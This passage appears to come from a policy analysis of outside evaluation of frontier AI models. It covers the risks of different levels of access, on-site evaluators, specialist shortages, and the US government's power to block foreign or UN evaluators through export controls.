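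The risks grow with the depth of access, from leaked answers when a tester can only query the model to the loss of the whole model when the tester holds its weights. The RUSI report rates the severity of each risk for six types of access and matches the risks with precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access a test requires and ending it on a fixed date. The report treats the problem as manageable and says that developers currently restrict access more than shared rules would require because the risks are poorly understood.

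The RUSI report favors outside access, even though Google supported the project and staff from frontier AI companies took part in its workshops. The report leaves out government regulators and covers private evaluators and independent researchers. A UN unit might face more suspicion than either, since its staff would come from many countries, including some that the United States regards as rivals.

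Putting evaluators in the developer's offices keeps the weights in the building and lets the company supervise the visitors, but it raises the risk that they overhear trade secrets unrelated to their assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. On-site evaluation is probably the only way for a UN unit to examine the most sensitive models, because few companies would send their weights to a server in Geneva.

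The shortage of qualified people is a stronger objection to continuous assessment than cost. Charnock and colleagues want such assessment in at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. If each area needed a team as large as Apollo's at OpenAI, covering five companies would take 90 people. Their salaries would be trivial compared with what the companies spend on computing power. But AISI, one of the largest public testers, has just over 100 technical staff, so another 90 people with the same skills would be very hard to find.

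Public bodies can ease the shortage of specialists by limiting what they test. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the need for an outside evaluation depends on the use as well as the model. A model may need one when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. The shortage is also another reason to share work. If AISI, the AI Office and a UN unit agreed on one test and trusted one another's results, they would need fewer specialists than if each repeated everything, although some repetition helps catch mistakes.

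### The home government's veto

Under all of these designs, the US government could still stop an American company from sharing a model, even with evaluators who work inside the company. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, a British or Kenyan evaluator working at Anthropic might have to leave the project that day. The four organizations at OpenAI would have to check the nationality of everyone on their teams.

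Some proposals would increase the US government's control over evaluation. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators as well as control exports of the models. Under the clearinghouse proposal, a federal body would assign auditors to companies. These arrangements may be good for Americans, because US law can compel a company to cooperate with an auditor and a UN resolution cannot. Foreign governments would get better evidence but have less influence over who produces it.

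The EU's legal right to demand access is the strongest protection against a company's refusal, but it doesn't bind the US government. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that defining this right in detail would limit the risk of long legal battles over access.

A UN unit could ask the Commerce Department for an export license before it began work, covering named inspectors and a fixed set of tests. A sudden order like the one in June would then be less likely to end a test halfway through. The department could still revoke the license, and the unit would have little to offer in return for keeping it. The unit would have more leverage if several large countries made its results a condition for buying American models, because revoking the license would cost American companies sales.
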